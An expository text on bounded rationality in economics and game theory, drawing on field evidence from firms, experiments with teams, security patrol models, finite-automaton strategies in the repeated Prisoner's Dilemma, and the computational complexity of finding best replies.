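In 1996 the United States opened local telephone service to competition, and dozens of new companies had to choose which cities to enter. The same cities looked attractive to many of them, and many lost money because they had not expected so much competition. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, found that companies with more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors.

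A study of 234 medium-sized markets in 1998 estimated how many steps ahead each manager reasoned about rivals. A manager at step zero ignores the competition, one at step one expects everyone else to ignore it, and so on. The average was about 2.6 steps. The estimate was 26 percent higher for a manager with five years' experience than for one with one year. Among managers with little experience, a degree in economics or business was associated with about 40 percent more steps.

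Selection seems to have worked faster here than in Texas. Only 42 percent of the companies licensed in these markets in 1998 were still independent in 2002. Companies with higher estimated ability were more likely to survive, and average ability among those in the market had risen to 4.35 steps. Goldfarb and Xiao could not tell whether companies had learned or the weaker ones had disappeared. By 2002 companies could also see where their rivals had already gone, which made good choices easier.

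One result complicates the argument that large institutions behave like fully rational players. Companies that belonged to a larger telecommunications firm scored lower than other companies, even though their managers had more experience. Goldfarb and Xiao suspect that the parent firms rewarded these managers for fast growth and covered their losses. If so, the managers may have been responding sensibly to their own incentives while making poor choices for the company.

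This evidence is less direct than the Texas evidence, because Goldfarb and Xiao did not observe costs or profits. They infer ability from which markets a company entered. Experienced managers may avoid crowded markets because they have better inside information about rivals' plans, and Goldfarb and Xiao acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### Four years to reach equilibrium in Britain

A British market provides the best evidence that firms can find an equilibrium by learning. The electricity grid's frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz, so the grid operator pays some power stations to adjust their output at short notice. Until November 2005 it paid a fixed price for this service. After that, the owner of each generating unit set its own price once a month. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) followed the market for six years.

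At first, some firms experimented, some copied the leader and some left their bids unchanged for months. Ian Foy of Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". The average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20 per megawatt-hour by February 2007. Then two stations, Seabank and Barking, cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax, which then lowered its own bids. By May 2009 the price was £4.80, and for the rest of the study it stayed between £4.30 and £5.10, close to the level Doraszelski and colleagues calculated for an equilibrium.

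Supply and demand were fairly stable until mid-2009, so the earlier swings probably reflect learning. While prices were falling, versions of fictitious play that gave more weight to rivals' recent bids predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did. After prices settled, equilibrium predicted about as well as the best learning model, even though conditions had begun to change. This test is weaker than the one in Texas because the researchers had no direct cost data. They estimated costs from late bids by assuming that firms were behaving fairly rationally by then, so it is less surprising that the late bids look rational.

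The British firms took three and a half to four years to reach this point, or 42 to 48 monthly rounds of bidding. Texas firms bid that many times in two days, but many still did badly after a year. This may be partly because the British task was simpler. A British firm chose one price per unit each month, and the grid operator published every rival's bids and sales. A Texas firm submitted a whole schedule every hour and could see only its rivals' combined bids, two days late.

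Having someone responsible for the decision may also help. Drax hired a trader specifically for this market in 2006, and within a year its revenue there had more than tripled. Prices were rising for much of that time, so the hire does not explain all of the increase. But even Drax, the firm with the most to gain, did not have a specialist at the start.

### Mistakes that persist

Large American retailers pass up profits on decisions they make every week, even though they have detailed sales data and plenty of staff. In 2019 Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers in poorer areas respond more strongly to prices. They estimated that the median chain loses about $16 million a year compared with setting the best price for each store. A chain might have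 a good reason for uniform prices, such as avoiding accusations of unfairness, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow think managerial inertia is part of the explanation.

Professional American football has much higher stakes and an obvious measure of success. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick, either for three points or to send the ball far downfield, or it can "go for it", which means it tries to advance again and risks losing the ball where it stands. Suppose a team on fourth down is two yards from a touchdown, which is worth about seven points. A kick is almost certain to score three points. Going for it succeeds about three times in seven, so it also scores three points on average, but a failure leaves the opponents with the ball near their own goal line. Going for it is therefore better, but most coaches kicked in this situation early in a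 game.

David Romer used first-quarter plays from the 1998 to 2000 football seasons to work out the value of kicking or going for it on fourth down from every position on the field. When his analysis favoured going for it, teams kicked about nine times in ten. The owners wanted to win, but a coach who fails with an unusual decision may get more blame than one who loses in the usual way. Teams have since become much more willing to go for it, but the change took well over a decade in an industry with public results and few firms. Massey and Thaler, cited by Hortaçsu and colleagues, found that teams also consistently overvalue the earliest picks in the draft.

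### Are groups better players than individuals?

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of deciding as a group from the effects of money, staff and experience, which is hard to do in the field. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Cooper and Kagel, 2005) compared individuals with two-person teams in a game between a monopolist and a firm that might enter its market. The monopolist has high or low costs with equal probability, and only the monopolist knows which. It chooses an output from 1 to 7, and the other firm sees this output before deciding whether to enter. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist's costs are high.

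A monopolist who ignores the other firm chooses an output of 2 if its costs are high and 4 if they are low. At first, most players did this. A more strategic high-cost monopolist produces more to look like a low-cost one. In another version, where entry is more tempting, a low-cost monopolist needs to produce so much that a high-cost one could not profitably copy it.

Teams discovered these strategies faster than individuals, but this could happen simply because a team has two chances of including someone who sees the answer. If a person working alone finds it with probability p, at least one member of a pair should find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 51 percent when p = 0.3. Psychologists call this the "truth wins" standard, and groups in their experiments usually fall short of it. Cooper and Kagel's teams met or beat it in two of the three versions. Transcripts of the teams'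 conversations show that the important step was imagining the decision from the other firm's point of view.

The difference between teams and individuals was greatest when the researchers changed the payoffs partway through, so that copying a low-cost monopolist no longer worked. Experienced teams then did better than beginners, while experienced individuals did worse. This gives some support to the argument from institutions, because firms often face new rules. But teams were far from fully rational. Cooper and Kagel found in *Equilibrium selection in signaling games with teams* (2009) that teams' behaviour violated even the basic principle of ruling out moves that are always worse than some alternative.

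Real organisations also need a way to settle disagreements. In his study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that it is misleading to treat a government as a single person with a single purpose. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*. In their game, a threatened country knows whether it is strong or weak and either fights or gives in. If it fights, its opponent must decide whether to fight back without knowing the country's strength. In equilibrium, a weak country sometimes bluffs by fighting. Individuals made the decisions in some sessions, and teams of five voted in others.

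The voting rule can change a team's behaviour even if its members' opinions stay the same. Suppose each of five members independently votes to fight with probability 0.3. Under majority rule, the team fights 16 percent of the time. If backing down requires a unanimous vote, the team fights 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

The experiment confirmed that the rule matters. Teams were also more likely than individuals to choose the best reply to how their opponents were playing, which agrees with a 2012 review of earlier experiments by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter. But the outcomes were no closer to equilibrium than when individuals played. This may be because equilibrium in a bluffing game requires choosing actions with particular probabilities, and voting pushes a team away from them. Kim and colleagues found that a model in which everyone tosses a coin fitted the data for the weak country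 and its opponent better than equilibrium did.

### Patrols against an imperfect attacker

A security agency can use a computer to choose its strategy without assuming that its opponent does the same. Suppose the coast guard has one boat to protect a ferry terminal and a fuel depot. The boat stops any attack where it is present. An attack without the boat there would cause $6 million of damage at the terminal or $2 million at the depot. The attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible and can watch the patrols for months before choosing a target.

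If the boat guards the terminal with probability p, an attack there causes 6(1 − p) million dollars of damage on average, and an attack on the depot causes 2p million. The two amounts are equal at p = 0.75, so guarding the terminal three-quarters of the time limits the expected damage to $1.5 million whatever the attacker does.

Now suppose the attacker makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. A common model of this, called quantal response, assumes that the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the expected damage there and λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best reply. The table shows the expected damage, in millions of dollars, for λ = 0.5:

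| Time spent guarding the terminal | Attacker who makes mistakes | Attacker who chooses perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.42 | 1.60 |
| 88% | 1.37 | 1.76 |

In this model, the agency is fully rational but faces an imperfectly rational attacker. Its best schedule against this attacker is to guard the terminal 88 percent of the time. The depot is then by far the better target, but the attacker still chooses the terminal in 37 percent of cases, so the agency benefits from protecting the place where an attack would do the most harm.

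Security agencies have used models of both full and bounded rationality. A system introduced at Los Angeles airport in 2007 assumed that attackers would choose the best reply to the schedule of checkpoints and patrols. PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in Boston in 2011, assumed quantal response, a form of bounded rationality.

Moving first also makes the agency's calculation easier. The agency does not have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because the attacker responds to a schedule the agency has already chosen. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that in any two-player game, one can compute the best strategy to commit to in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, if the opponent will choose a best reply. For each possible target, a linear program finds the agency's best schedule among those that make this target the attacker's best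 choice. The agency then picks the best of these schedules. Assuming a less rational opponent can make the calculation harder. With quantal response, the attacker's probabilities change nonlinearly with the schedule, so linear programming no longer solves the problem exactly.

The agency also has to know λ, but attacks on ports are too rare to estimate it reliably. If the attacker chooses perfectly, the 88 percent schedule allows $260,000 more damage than the cautious one. An unsure agency could guard the terminal 80 percent of the time, which gives up some of the benefit against an imperfect attacker but adds only $100,000 to the worst-case damage.

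## How does restricting the set of strategies model bounded rationality?

Theorists often model players' limits by restricting each player to part of the strategy set. They keep the game's rules and payoffs and look for equilibria of the restricted game. The players still choose the best strategy available to them. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) accordingly explains some apparently irrational behaviour as the result of limited agents "making quite rational choices".

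Restricting the set of strategies does not describe how people think. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) contrasts this approach with research on decision procedures, such as that of Rubinstein's traders, who try each option once and keep whichever did best.

Restricting the players' strategies can destroy equilibria by removing strategies they use. An equilibrium survives if the players keep all the strategies it uses. Restriction can also create new equilibria, because a combination of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating, and the players now have fewer ways to deviate.

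Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium if each player keeps finitely many pure strategies and may randomise among them. If players cannot randomise, there may be no equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

### Strategies as machines

The best-known restrictions limit the complexity of a strategy, which theorists usually measure with a finite automaton. This machine has a fixed number of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state.

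Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a tournament of strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, as Wu and Luo recount in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. As an automaton it needs two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
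|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Neyman finds the number of states a strategy needs in a game with no last round by counting the different strategies it can continue as after any history. Tit-for-tat continues either as itself or as a version that begins by defecting, so it needs two states. Always defecting continues only as itself, so it needs one.

Limiting the number of states greatly shrinks the strategy set. Only 26 strategies in the hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma need two states or fewer.

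### Tit-for-tat against itself

Take the same payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. The table shows what a player can earn against tit-for-tat over four rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Player's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves | Player's payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C | C C C C | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 | 12 |
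| C C C D | C C C C | 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| C C D D | C C C D | 3 + 3 + 4 + 1 | 11 |
| D C C C | C D C C | 4 + 0 + 3 + 3 | 10 |
| D D D D | C D D D | 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 7 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with unrestricted strategies, tit-for-tat against itself is not an equilibrium, because a player earns one point more by defecting only in the last round than by cooperating throughout. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* state that it becomes an equilibrium if the game has n rounds and the players' machines may have at least two states but fewer than n.

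The first step is to show that no other deviation raises a player's payoff. With these payoffs, a player gets 3 whenever the other player cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Against tit-for-tat, a defection before the last round therefore gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, for a net loss of 2. A defection in the last round gains 1 with no later loss. A player who defects d times before the last round gets 3n − 2d, plus 1 if they also defect in the last round. This is more than 3n only if the player defects in the last round and never before it.

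The second step is to show that this deviation takes n states. While a player cooperates, tit-for-tat also cooperates, so the player's machine receives the same input every round and its current state alone determines the next one. If the machine returned to an earlier state by round n, it would keep looping through states in which it had already cooperated, so it would cooperate in round n too. To defect for the first time in round n, it must therefore be in a new state every round, which takes n states.

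A machine with fewer than n states therefore cannot earn more than 3n against tit-for-tat, and neither can a random choice among such machines. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, so both players can use it, and neither can gain by switching.

Always defecting needs only one state and is an equilibrium of the original game, so it remains an equilibrium under the restriction. The restriction therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it makes cooperation possible by putting the players in much the same position as people who don't know when the game will end. Wu and Luo (2020), in *Summary for Presentation*, note that cooperation is also possible without a limit on complexity if the game goes on forever or if the number of rounds is unknown or random.

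### Cooperation between much larger machines

If the machines have n states or more, each player can defect in the last round, and cooperation between two tit-for-tat players begins to unravel from the end. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that other strategies can sustain cooperation between far larger machines. He considered machines with between n^(1/k) and n^k states, for any whole number k. If n is large enough, the restricted game has an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff of 3. For k = 10 and 10,000 rounds, this range is 3 to 10⁴⁰ states.

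Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality*, raised the upper limit further. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives their result. Let ε be the amount by which the average payoff may fall short of 3, and let

c = ε/(12(1 + ε)).

If at least one player has fewer than 2^(cn) states and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε. For ε = 0.1, c is about 0.0076, and the formula gives:

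| Rounds | States allowed by the formula |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 191 |
| 10,000 | about 2⁷⁶, or 6 × 10²² |

The formula is useful only for long games. At 100 rounds the limit is too low even for tit-for-tat, and at 1,000 rounds it is lower than the 999 states that the simple proof above allows. The result also applies only if n is large enough, so the formula alone does not guarantee that cooperation is possible in a game of a given length.

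If both players have at least 2^(n−1) states in a game of n rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. For 10,000 rounds, 2^(n−1) has more than 3,000 digits, so there is a vast range of state counts between the two results.

### How the players use up each other's memory

The proof for large machines gives the players something to remember, so that they have no states left for counting to the last round:

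1. In the first d rounds, each player shows a "business card", a randomly chosen string of cooperations and defections.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out their scores, because a card with more defections earns more.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They prove that they remember the cards by cooperating in each position where the two cards match and defecting where they differ. Then they return to step 3.

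If either player departs from this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

For example, if Ann's card is C D D and Bob's is D D C, in step 4 both play D C D. Since they always make the same move, neither exploits the other.

Suppose the cards have ten moves, the game has 10,000 rounds, and steps 3 and 4 together take 200. Ann's machine has her own card built in, but it must remember which of 1,024 possible cards Bob showed. It needs about 200 states to count the rounds for each possible card, or about 205,000 states in all. To defect in the last round after one particular card, the machine must count through almost the whole game in that case, which takes about 9,800 more states.

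If she has no spare states, she can deviate only by forgetting how to respond to 49 other cards. She would then gain a point one time in 1,024, but 49 times in 1,024 she would fail to repeat the combined string, and Bob would defect for the remaining 9,700 or so rounds. Deviating would therefore lower her expected payoff.

Longer cards fill more memory, but they leave fewer rounds for cooperation. In this example, the players defect in about half of the ten rounds of step 4, which lowers the average payoff from 3 to about 2.95. With a larger acceptable loss ε, the cards can be longer and can fill the memory of larger machines.

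Neyman described his bounds as "possibly very large", but the number of states is a misleading measure of size because a memory of b bits has 2^b states. 2⁷⁶ states correspond to only 76 bits, while recording the other player's moves in a 10,000-round game takes 10,000 bits. The condition for cooperation is therefore that at least one player can store less than one percent of the other's moves, which is less than a person with a notebook can store.

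### Too many equilibria

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Neyman, 1998) extends Neyman's earlier result to other two-player games. It shows that as the game gets longer and the machines get larger, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set of all feasible and individually rational payoffs, provided that the bound on at least one machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially. "Individually rational" means that each player gets at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent.

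In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure an average of 1 by always defecting. In equilibrium, the players could average 3 each or 1 each. They could also average close to 3.5 and 1.5 by alternating between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only one player, always the same one, defects.

The full-rationality model of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma predicts a single outcome, constant defection, although Neyman points out that people in experiments do better than that. The restricted game allows for what they do, but it also allows for almost anything else, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a prediction.

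### Outguessing a smaller machine

Neyman traces part of his interest in the subject to the mathematician Alan Hoffman. In the early 1950s, engineers were playing noughts and crosses on SEAC, an early American computer. Hoffman wondered what game theorists would think of a fair game that becomes unfair because the players' programs limit them.

In repeated matching pennies, if both players use finite automata, play must eventually enter a cycle. A player with a much larger automaton can work out the opponent's strategy and win every round from then on.

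A player with a larger machine needs exponentially more states to exploit a smaller one fully. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in a long zero-sum game between large machines, a player gains almost nothing from having only polynomially more states than the opponent. The player with the smaller machine, which has k states, can choose k coin tosses at random and repeat them forever. There are 2^k such sequences, too many for the opponent to tell apart without an exponentially larger machine. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that when the larger machine has roughly 2^k states, its owner does nearly as well as someone who knows each move in advance.

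A player facing a sufficiently smaller machine doesn't need to randomise. Neyman showed that some fixed sequences protect the player almost as well as tossing a coin, because the opponent's machine is too small to exploit the pattern.

### Short memories and short programs

Another common restriction is bounded recall, which lets a player's move depend only on the last m rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs a recall of one round. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) describes finite automata and bounded recall as the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games.

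The proof about tit-for-tat carries over to bounded recall. Suppose players remember at most n − 2 rounds and have no clock. A player who has always cooperated with tit-for-tat remembers n − 2 rounds of mutual cooperation both before round n − 1 and before round n. The player must therefore make the same move in both rounds and cannot defect only in the last. So tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium here too.

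In a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma, players who remember only the previous 98 rounds can still cooperate in equilibrium because they cannot tell when the final round has arrived. Representing all their possible memories could take an automaton with as many as 4⁹⁸ states. If the players could use any automaton of that size, the only equilibrium outcome would be constant defection.

Restricting players to finite automata excludes some strategies that people would find simple. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) gives the example of defecting only if the other player has defected more often than cooperated. This strategy requires a running tally, which can grow without limit in a game with no last round. No finite automaton can keep such a tally, but a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, can.

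Limiting the length of a Turing machine's program is quite different from limiting the number of states, since a short program can count to a million. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that such a limit can sustain approximate cooperation, under an additional hypothesis. In 2005 Lacôte found that cooperation is possible in finitely repeated games if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds. Yannakakis and Papadimitriou similarly compare the number of rounds with a number of bits in their result.

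Chen and colleagues limited running time and storage instead, and found that these limits create new equilibria in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some strategies do badly against an opponent with unlimited computing power but are safe when each player knows the other is limited.

### Mistakes and noise

Cooperation that depends on filling up the other player's memory is fragile. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein call this fragility the main drawback of the automata approach, because the complicated pattern of play will collapse if there is noise.

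Suppose each move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out wrong. With two players, a mistake happens about once every 500 rounds. In the business-card scheme, any mistake leads to permanent defection, so the players would cooperate for only about 500 rounds of a 10,000-round game and average about 1.1 points a round. Two players using tit-for-tat do better, but a single mistake still makes them take turns defecting, and each averages 2 points a round until another mistake changes the pattern.

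Mor and Rosenschein propose limiting time instead of memory. In their version, the game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and each comparison takes a player one tick. Each player cooperates until the other fails to cooperate, then defects for the rest of the game. Checking the other player's last move uses up the one comparison a player can make per tick. A player who also checks whether the game is about to end misses a move, and the other player responds by defecting. A player therefore loses more by checking the clock than he or she can gain from a last-minute defection.

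This argument does not require a pattern that fills any player's memory, which removes one source of fragility. But one mistaken move still ends cooperation permanently in this equilibrium. Mor and Rosenschein suggest that the game would be less vulnerable to noise if players could leave and find a new partner.

### Choosing among a few plausible rules

The economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite restrict strategies far more severely, often to two or three simple rules. In *Plausible theories of behavior* (2011), they argue that people cannot find the best strategy in a huge set. People would need detailed knowledge they have no way of getting to find it by reasoning, and would have to find out how well each strategy performs to find it by learning. Trying would also be unwise, because circumstances change and a strategy tailored to one situation may fail in the next.

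Suppose a company estimates that an oil field is worth $12 million, while fields of this kind average $8 million. If errors in its estimates vary as much as the fields' true values do, and both follow a bell curve, the best guess is $10 million, halfway between the two. To calculate this, the company has to know the average, the spread of true values and the spread of its own errors. Compte and Postlewaite find it more plausible that a decision maker compares a few rules, such as "trust the estimate" and "subtract a fixed amount", and learns from experience which works best.

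The same method gives a simple model of reputation. A seller decides how much effort to make, and a buyer chooses among three rules: always buy, never buy, or buy until disappointed. Under the third rule, the buyer stops with probability q after a disappointing purchase, then returns with probability λ in each later period. If each purchase satisfies the buyer with probability p, the buyer is in the market a fraction λ/(λ + q(1 − p)) of the time.

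With λ = 0.2 and q = 0.5, a seller who satisfies the buyer 50 percent of the time sells in 44 percent of periods, and a seller who satisfies the buyer 90 percent of the time sells in 80 percent of periods. The third rule therefore gives the seller a reason to make an effort. If the buyer had only the other two rules, the seller would make no effort and the buyer would never buy.

The buyer must also have a reason to use the third rule. If the seller were always good enough, the buyer would do better to always buy, and the seller's incentive would disappear. The rule can be worth using if the seller's costs or the buyer's tastes vary over time, because it helps the buyer stay away during bad periods.

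Compte and Postlewaite also apply the method to partnerships in which each person sees only a noisy signal of the other's effort. Each partner can always make an effort, never make one, or switch between a normal mood, in which they make an effort, and an upset mood, in which they don't. A bad signal makes a normal partner upset with probability h. An upset partner recovers with a fixed probability each period, and a good signal adds a chance k of recovery.

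Cooperation is an equilibrium for some values of these probabilities, but only if h is smaller than k. If h is too small, the other partner can get away with making no effort. If k is too small, the partners struggle to return to cooperation after a bad spell, and each would do better by always making an effort. Because the model includes noise from the start, this cooperation survives mistakes that would destroy the business-card scheme.

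### Is the restriction arbitrary?

In the hundred-round game, tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium if the limit is 99 states, but not if it is 100. It is hard to see how a modeller could use evidence about people to choose the limit. Neyman's theorems partly answer this objection, because in very long games cooperation is possible over a very wide range of limits.

The result also holds for some other types of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs a finite automaton with a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that makes decisions by adding up weighted inputs. Each type can carry out strategies that the other cannot. With suitable limits on complexity, the players can still cooperate in almost every round.

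These answers explain little about cooperation in short games. In a ten-round game, the proof about tit-for-tat requires machines with fewer than ten states, but anyone who can count to ten can defect in the last round. If people cooperate in such a game, it is probably not because they lose track of the rounds.

Compte and Postlewaite's models face the same objection, since somebody has to pick the rules. Compte and Postlewaite reply that this is no more ad hoc than a standard model's assumption about the probabilities of the situations a player might face. In their account, people quickly learn which of their rules works best in a particular game, while the set of rules evolves slowly in response to all the problems they encounter. *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2019) makes restricting strategies the central method for modelling people of limited sophistication.

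This justification is close to Simon's idea that people choose from a "considered" subset of the alternatives. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2023) makes the connection explicit by treating the restricted set as the strategies that players gain experience with. In an auction, for example, a complete strategy specifies a bid for every value the bidder might place on the item. Compte lets bidders choose only among linear rules, such as bidding 60 percent of the value. He finds that giving them a richer set of rules does not necessarily make learning more stable, even if the set includes the equilibrium of the full game.

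The results still depend heavily on which rules the modeller allows. In the reputation model, adding one rule changes the predicted outcome from no trade to trade. A modeller who adds that rule after observing trade has explained very little, unless the same rules also predict behaviour in other situations.

A model that restricts players to simple strategies still assumes that they can find the best of those strategies without difficulty. This assumption is reasonable if a company spends months designing a rule for its staff to apply in seconds, or if players can learn from experience which of three rules works best. It is less reasonable if the strategies are automata with thousands of states, because finding the best automaton of limited size can itself be a hard computational problem.

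## Is a game with restricted strategies easier to solve?

Restricting the players' strategies may not make a game easier for them, because the restricted game may have no equilibrium, or its equilibrium may be at least as hard to compute as the original game's.

### When an equilibrium disappears

Matching pennies has no equilibrium if the players may use only pure strategies, but it still has one under a milder restriction. Suppose the players bet a dollar a round, and Row, who wins if the coins match, has to show heads at least 60 percent of the time. Column's best reply is to show tails every time, and Row's best reply to that is to show heads as rarely as the rule allows, which is 60 percent of the time. Neither player gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Row loses 20 cents a round on average, compared with zero in the original game.

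Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso explained the difference in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*. A set of strategies is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The probabilities of heads from 0.6 to 1 form a convex set, but the two pure strategies, 0 and 1, do not. Bowling and Veloso proved that the restricted game has an equilibrium if the players move only once and each player's set is convex and includes its end points.

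Even a small gap in the set of allowed strategies can eliminate the equilibrium. Suppose Row may choose any probability of heads except those between 0.4 and 0.6. If Row chooses 0.6 or more, Column plays tails, and Row then does best by never showing heads. Column switches to heads, Row switches back, and the cycle never ends because the gap excludes the fifty-fifty strategy that would stop it.

Convexity is not enough when players move more than once. Suppose a smuggler comes to two forks, one after the other. They look alike and he forgets whether he has already passed one, so he must turn left with the same probability at both. Two left turns lead to the west road, two right turns lead to the east road, and one turn each way leads to a police station. A guard watches either the west or the east road.

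If the guard watches each road half the time, the smuggler gets through half the time by always turning left or always turning right. If he tosses a coin at each fork, he ends up at the police station half the time and gets through only a quarter of the time. His best replies are therefore to always turn left or always turn right, and any mixture of the two does worse. But the guard will then watch the road he picks, and the smuggler will want to switch to the other. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even though the smuggler may turn left with any probability from 0 to 1. Bowling and Veloso proved that an equilibrium exists if both the strategy sets and the sets of best replies are convex.

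A smuggler with a normal memory could toss one coin before setting out and turn the same way twice. He would get through half the time whatever the guard did, while the forgetful smuggler can guarantee getting through only a quarter of the time. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) calls a player's gain from perfect recall the value of recall, and found that in general it has no upper limit.

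In some games, these problems cannot arise. If all players share the same payoff, the best combination of strategies available to them is an equilibrium, because nobody can improve on it. An equilibrium also exists if each player's set of available strategies is convex and the players' moves do not affect which situation comes next. Bowling and Veloso give the example of a space probe on a fixed path, whose instruments each decide what data to gather.

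Restriction can also speed up learning. In one experiment, two programs learned to play Colonel Blotto, one dividing four regiments between two battlefields and the other dividing three. The program with four regiments won about 1.56 points a game on average. When two of its regiments were placed at random, its average fell to zero, but the programs settled on their strategies much sooner.

### Finding the best reply to a machine

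If the players choose among finite automata and can randomise, an equilibrium exists, but each player still has to find a best reply. This is easy against a single known machine. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated forever and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which has two states. A player can keep it in its cooperative state and earn 3 a round, keep it in its defecting state and earn 1, or alternate between the two and earn 4 and 0, an average of 2, so cooperating is best. Against a machine with k states, the player has to find the loop through at most k states with the highest average payoff, which takes polynomial time.

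Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, found that computing a best-response automaton is easy for any fixed number of players but becomes difficult if the number can grow. A player has to keep track of every combination of states the opponents' automata could be in, and ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion combinations.

A similar result holds for players with short memories. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers games that go on forever, in which players value later payoffs less. If a player's opponents remember only the last κ rounds, the player has a best reply that also depends only on those rounds, even if the player could remember everything. So when all players have this limit, every equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the original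 one. Unlike the memory limit in the hundred-round game, this one narrows the search without adding equilibria.

A best reply is harder to find if the player does not know which machine the opponent is using. Suppose the opponent's machine either always cooperates or cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The player can test which one it is by defecting once. In a long game, the player could then earn about 4 a round against the first machine but only about 1 against the second, compared with 3 for never defecting. The test is worthwhile only if the first machine is more than two-thirds likely. With many possible machines, the player has to weigh a huge number of such tests.

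Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that under the usual assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can find a best-reply automaton in general, unless the number of automata the opponent might be using is fixed in advance. Even checking whether a given automaton is a best reply is hard, so players may not recognise an equilibrium. The best reply may also lie outside the restricted set. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that the best reply to a random choice among limited-memory strategies may have to change over time in a way that no finite memory can reproduce.

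Chen and colleagues studied opponents that are computer programs with a limited running time. Such a program could treat the other player's first hundred moves as the values of a hundred true-or-false variables, and cooperate for the rest of the game only if those values satisfied every condition on a list. The program runs quickly, but a player who wants its cooperation has to solve a satisfiability problem. Finding a best reply to a program that runs in polynomial time is therefore NP-hard, and in fact NP-complete. If the limit is on memory instead, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and is probably harder still.

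Removing the limits on strategies does not make a game easier to solve. Chen and colleagues describe a 1994 result by Vicki Knoblauch, which shows that in games that go on forever, no program can carry out a best reply to certain other programs.

### Why forgetting makes zero-sum games hard

A poor memory reduces the number of strategies a player can use, but it can make the best strategy much harder to find. Suppose a quizmaster shows a player one condition from a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The quizmaster then asks for the values of A, B and C, and the player wins if the answers satisfy the condition.

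A player with a normal memory always wins. A player who forgets the condition and all earlier answers before each question has to give the same answer about A whichever condition the quizmaster showed. This player is certain to win only if one set of answers satisfies every condition on the list. Deciding whether such a set exists is the satisfiability problem again, even though the game tree is small, with at most 8,000 endings for a thousand conditions of three variables each.

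Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that if one player in a two-player zero-sum game is forgetful, it is in general NP-hard to decide from the game tree whether that player can guarantee a given payoff. The problem is harder still if both players are forgetful. The best strategy may involve irrational probabilities. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) states that the problem remains NP-hard even when there is only one player and a fixed margin of error is allowed.

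The smuggler example shows why linear programming no longer works when a player is forgetful. If the smuggler turns left with probability q at each fork, he reaches the west road with probability q², which is not linear in q. A player with perfect recall could choose the probability of "left, then left" directly, which would keep the problem linear.

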